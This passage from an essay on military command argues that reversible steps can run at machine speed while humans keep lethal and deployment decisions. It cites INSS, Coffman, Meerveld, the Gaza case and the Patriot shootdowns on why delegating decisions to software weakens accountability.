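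The review at the damaged base took 12 minutes, from 14:01 to 14:13. Suppose the tanker needed 15 minutes to reach the fighters. Because it had turned at 14:01, the review didn't delay the refuelling. If the centre had waited for the general before moving the tanker, the fighters would have refuelled 12 minutes later. Starting the reversible steps early saved as much time as removing every human check would have, and it gave the wing time to discover that the loaders had gone.

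Review slows a deployment even less. If moving a squadron's fuel and missiles takes ten days, an hour spent questioning the plan adds about 0.4 per cent to the total. Staff could use a faster planning tool to examine more possible attacks and still finish earlier than before.

The hardest cases are those where commanders have only minutes to decide and no rule fits, such as whether to send four rearmed fighters to help another base. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the US National Defense University, proposes running the surrounding tasks at machine speed while a human makes the decision itself. It argues that going further would not be worth the loss of accountability. Commanders who follow this approach may sometimes act later than an opponent who leaves the decision to software. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia,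 North Korea and Iran are trying to replace people with AI, but his example was a weapon that fires when its sensor detects movement. That is weak evidence about whether their commanders will let software decide where squadrons go.

Accounts also differ on where the pressure for speed comes from. The Dutch researcher Herwin Meerveld argues in Trialoog's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield* that war is already too fast for people, which pushes armed forces towards AI. In Amoroso and colleagues' account of Gaza, the pressure came from superiors, who demanded more because software could supply more. A commander can usually tell which applies by asking what would happen if she took another five minutes. If the fighters would run out of fuel, the deadline is real and she should have settled as much as possible in advance. If the only consequence would be a worse figure in a headquarters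 report, she can take the five minutes.

Making a decision in advance is still delegation, and people can do it badly. Trusting the Patriot's automatic settings was one such decision. If the Army had required commanders to renew it every week, someone might have questioned it after the Tornado was shot down and before the second shootdown.
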